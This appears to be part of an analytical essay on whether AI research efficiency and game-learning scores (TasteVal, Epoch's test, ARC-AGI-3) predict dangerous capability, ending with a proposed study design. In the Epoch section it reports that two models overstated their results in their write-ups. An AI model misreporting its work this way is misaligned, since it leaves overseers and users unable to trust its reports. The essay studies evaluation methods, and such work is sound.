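The tasks have a clear score that is quick to calculate, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher never learned how its work would be scored. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had the clear score.

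Models also won without having new ideas. None of the 540 final submissions by 18 models contained a component that wasn't already in the research literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either. TasteVal gives every Researcher its problem, so it can't show whether a model would choose one worth working on.

The experts still had some better habits than Claude Fable 5.1. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. The model rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

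Forecasts can be very sensitive to these numbers. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their rate of improvement into an AI Futures Project model that forecasts when superintelligent AI will arrive, the median date moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend will continue and apply to research on thousands of processors, and that the unmeasured parts of research skill will improve equally fast.

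METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) applies a similar idea to people who use AI. In its pilot, participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster with the help of a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design measures time to an equal result, so a difference in speed shows up even if both groups eventually succeed. However, it measures people and models together, and on only one task.

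### Research that the models could not do

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI set a harder problem. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but already knew about the method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can discover new methods.

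The models failed this test despite a large budget. This is good evidence that they could not match a particular human discovery in these conditions. It is weaker evidence about their ability to do research in general, because the test covered only one method, which most human researchers wouldn't have found either.

The results of TasteVal and Epoch's test are compatible, because a researcher can be very efficient at improving a known approach and still fail to find a new one. An evaluator who expects danger to come from many small improvements should give more weight to efficiency at improving known approaches, while one who expects it to require a breakthrough should give more weight to the ability to find new ones.

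The models differ more on everyday research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 lead Epoch's index of general capability with roughly equal scores, but on the work tasks Fable averaged 82% of the standard and Astra 65%.

### Why a high correlation would not be enough

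The obvious next step is to plot game scores against results on research or cybersecurity tests. ARC Prize has made a similar but looser argument for its older puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* credits ARC-AGI-1 with identifying the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 more precisely than any other benchmark, and notes that products based on such models then became widely useful for programming. This evidence favours the series, but it concerns only one change in how developers built models and includes no measure of harm. The older puzzles also measured success without counting actions.

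A plot for ARC-AGI-3 would probably show a strong correlation, because nearly everything about AI systems has improved at the same time. Suppose that two scores both rise with a model's release date but are otherwise unrelated. If the date accounts for a variance of 9 in each score and chance for a variance of 1, their correlation is

$$r=\frac{9}{9+1}=0.9$$

Among models released on the same day, the correlation would be zero.

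In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model's compute multiplier with its score on Epoch's general index. Two straight lines, one for models before GPT-5.2 and one for later models, explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the multiplier. The fit for release dates explained 96%, so the general index did no better than release date.

Differences in scale also complicate the comparison. The official ARC-AGI-3 score rose twentyfold, from 1.5% for Opus 4.8 to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.84 on all eight TasteVal tasks, and Opus 5 had 1.12 on four of them. The task sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but research efficiency clearly didn't rise twentyfold. A score that stays near zero and then rises sharply can make steady progress look sudden. A rank correlation avoids some of this distortion because it uses only the order of the models.

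### A test that could decide it

The useful question is whether action efficiency predicts dangerous capability better than an evaluator could from success rates and release dates alone. A test would go roughly like this:

1. Choose about 50 models from many developers, with several from each period, so that release date doesn't decide the result.
2. Run them all on new games in one fixed harness, several times each. Record the success rate and the uncapped action ratio separately, and don't stop slow attempts early.
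3. Some months later, have a second team that hasn't seen the game results test the models on research tasks and on cybersecurity tasks in a sealed environment. Record success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.
4. Predict those outcomes from success rate, release date and a general index. Then add the action ratio and see whether the predictions improve for developers whose models played no part in fitting them.

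The delay in step 3 matters because an early warning has to work in advance. It also gives the second team time to build good tools for each model and to pick tasks that nobody had in mind when the games were made. The last check in step 4 resembles one that METR uses for its time horizons, in which METR leaves out a whole family of similar tasks and predicts the results on them. Leaving out one model at a time would be too easy a test, because models from the same developer often share training data and methods.

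The number of models needs to be large. A *partial correlation* is what remains of a correlation after allowing for other factors, here success rate and release date. If a study found a partial correlation of 0.5 between action efficiency and later capability, the standard approximation gives these 95% intervals:

| Models in the study | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.32 to 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.04 to 0.78 |
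| 50 | 0.25 to 0.69 |

Results from ten models would be compatible with almost any relationship between learning speed and dangerous capability. Fifty models from five developers provide less information than 50 independent models because models from the same developer are related, and running one model at six reasoning settings does not count as testing six models.

Without their provider's memory features, performance drops far more for some models than for others, so the games run in a fixed harness also need a second set run with each provider's features. If the action ratio predicted later results in only one kind of harness, it might be measuring note-taking habits.

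The results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts are the best test of the argument from risk. If fast learning matters because some tasks allow few attempts, the action ratio should improve predictions most for success on the first attempt and least for success within 100. If it improved all three predictions equally, it would more likely reflect general ability that the other measures had missed. If it improved none, evaluators could drop it from their warning systems and keep the success rate.

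A game score that predicts dangerous capability can stop doing so once developers train models to raise it. A developer could test this by giving one of two copies of a model extra practice on small games. If the practised copy then learned games faster but did no better on the research and cybersecurity tasks, a high game score would no longer be a reliable sign of danger. If it also did better on those tasks, the practice itself would deserve a safety review.

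### Too little spread at either end

ARC-AGI-3 scores are now a poor basis for such a study because the leading models are bunched near 100%. Random variation between runs then hides whatever differences remain. If chance affects only the game scores, the correlation that an evaluator observes is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}}+V_{\text{noise}}}}$$

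where $V_{\text{true}}$ is the variance of the models' real differences and $V_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance from chance. Suppose the true correlation is 0.7 and chance moves scores by about one point. When the models' real scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the observed correlation is still 0.70. When it is half a point, the observed correlation falls to 0.31.

A reasonable guess is that the noise in these scores is about one point. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra's score with its provider's features rose by 1.5 points from the medium to the high reasoning setting, then fell by the same amount at the next setting. Nothing suggests that the high setting made it a better learner.

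Scores near a test's maximum can hide differences between models, as they did for GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. With their providers' features, Astra scored slightly higher, but Fable did much better on Epoch's work tasks. In the Standard harness, where neither model was near the maximum, Fable led by 11 points, in agreement with the work tasks. With only two models, the rankings would match half the time by chance, so this is at most a reason to prefer tests on which models score well below the maximum.

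The launch scores had the same problem at the low end, where four models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% and can't be told apart. Of the eight leading models with Standard scores from March to November 2026, six scored between 5% and 95%. Six models are far too few to test whether fast learning tracks dangerous capability after controlling for success rate and release date.

Using raw action counts helps only partly, because leading models rarely finish a game slowly, so there is little evidence of what slow completion predicts. A new study would need harder games that vary widely in difficulty, so that both weak and strong models get intermediate results.

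ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. It is considering how its next benchmarks could evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. TasteVal already leaves more room for models to improve, because its designers chose tasks on which the best possible result is far beyond what the experts achieved. But a direct comparison with an expert doesn't count any gains a model makes beyond the expert's best result. To calculate the compute multiplier for the newest models, Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare them with Opus 5 and convert the answer back into human terms.
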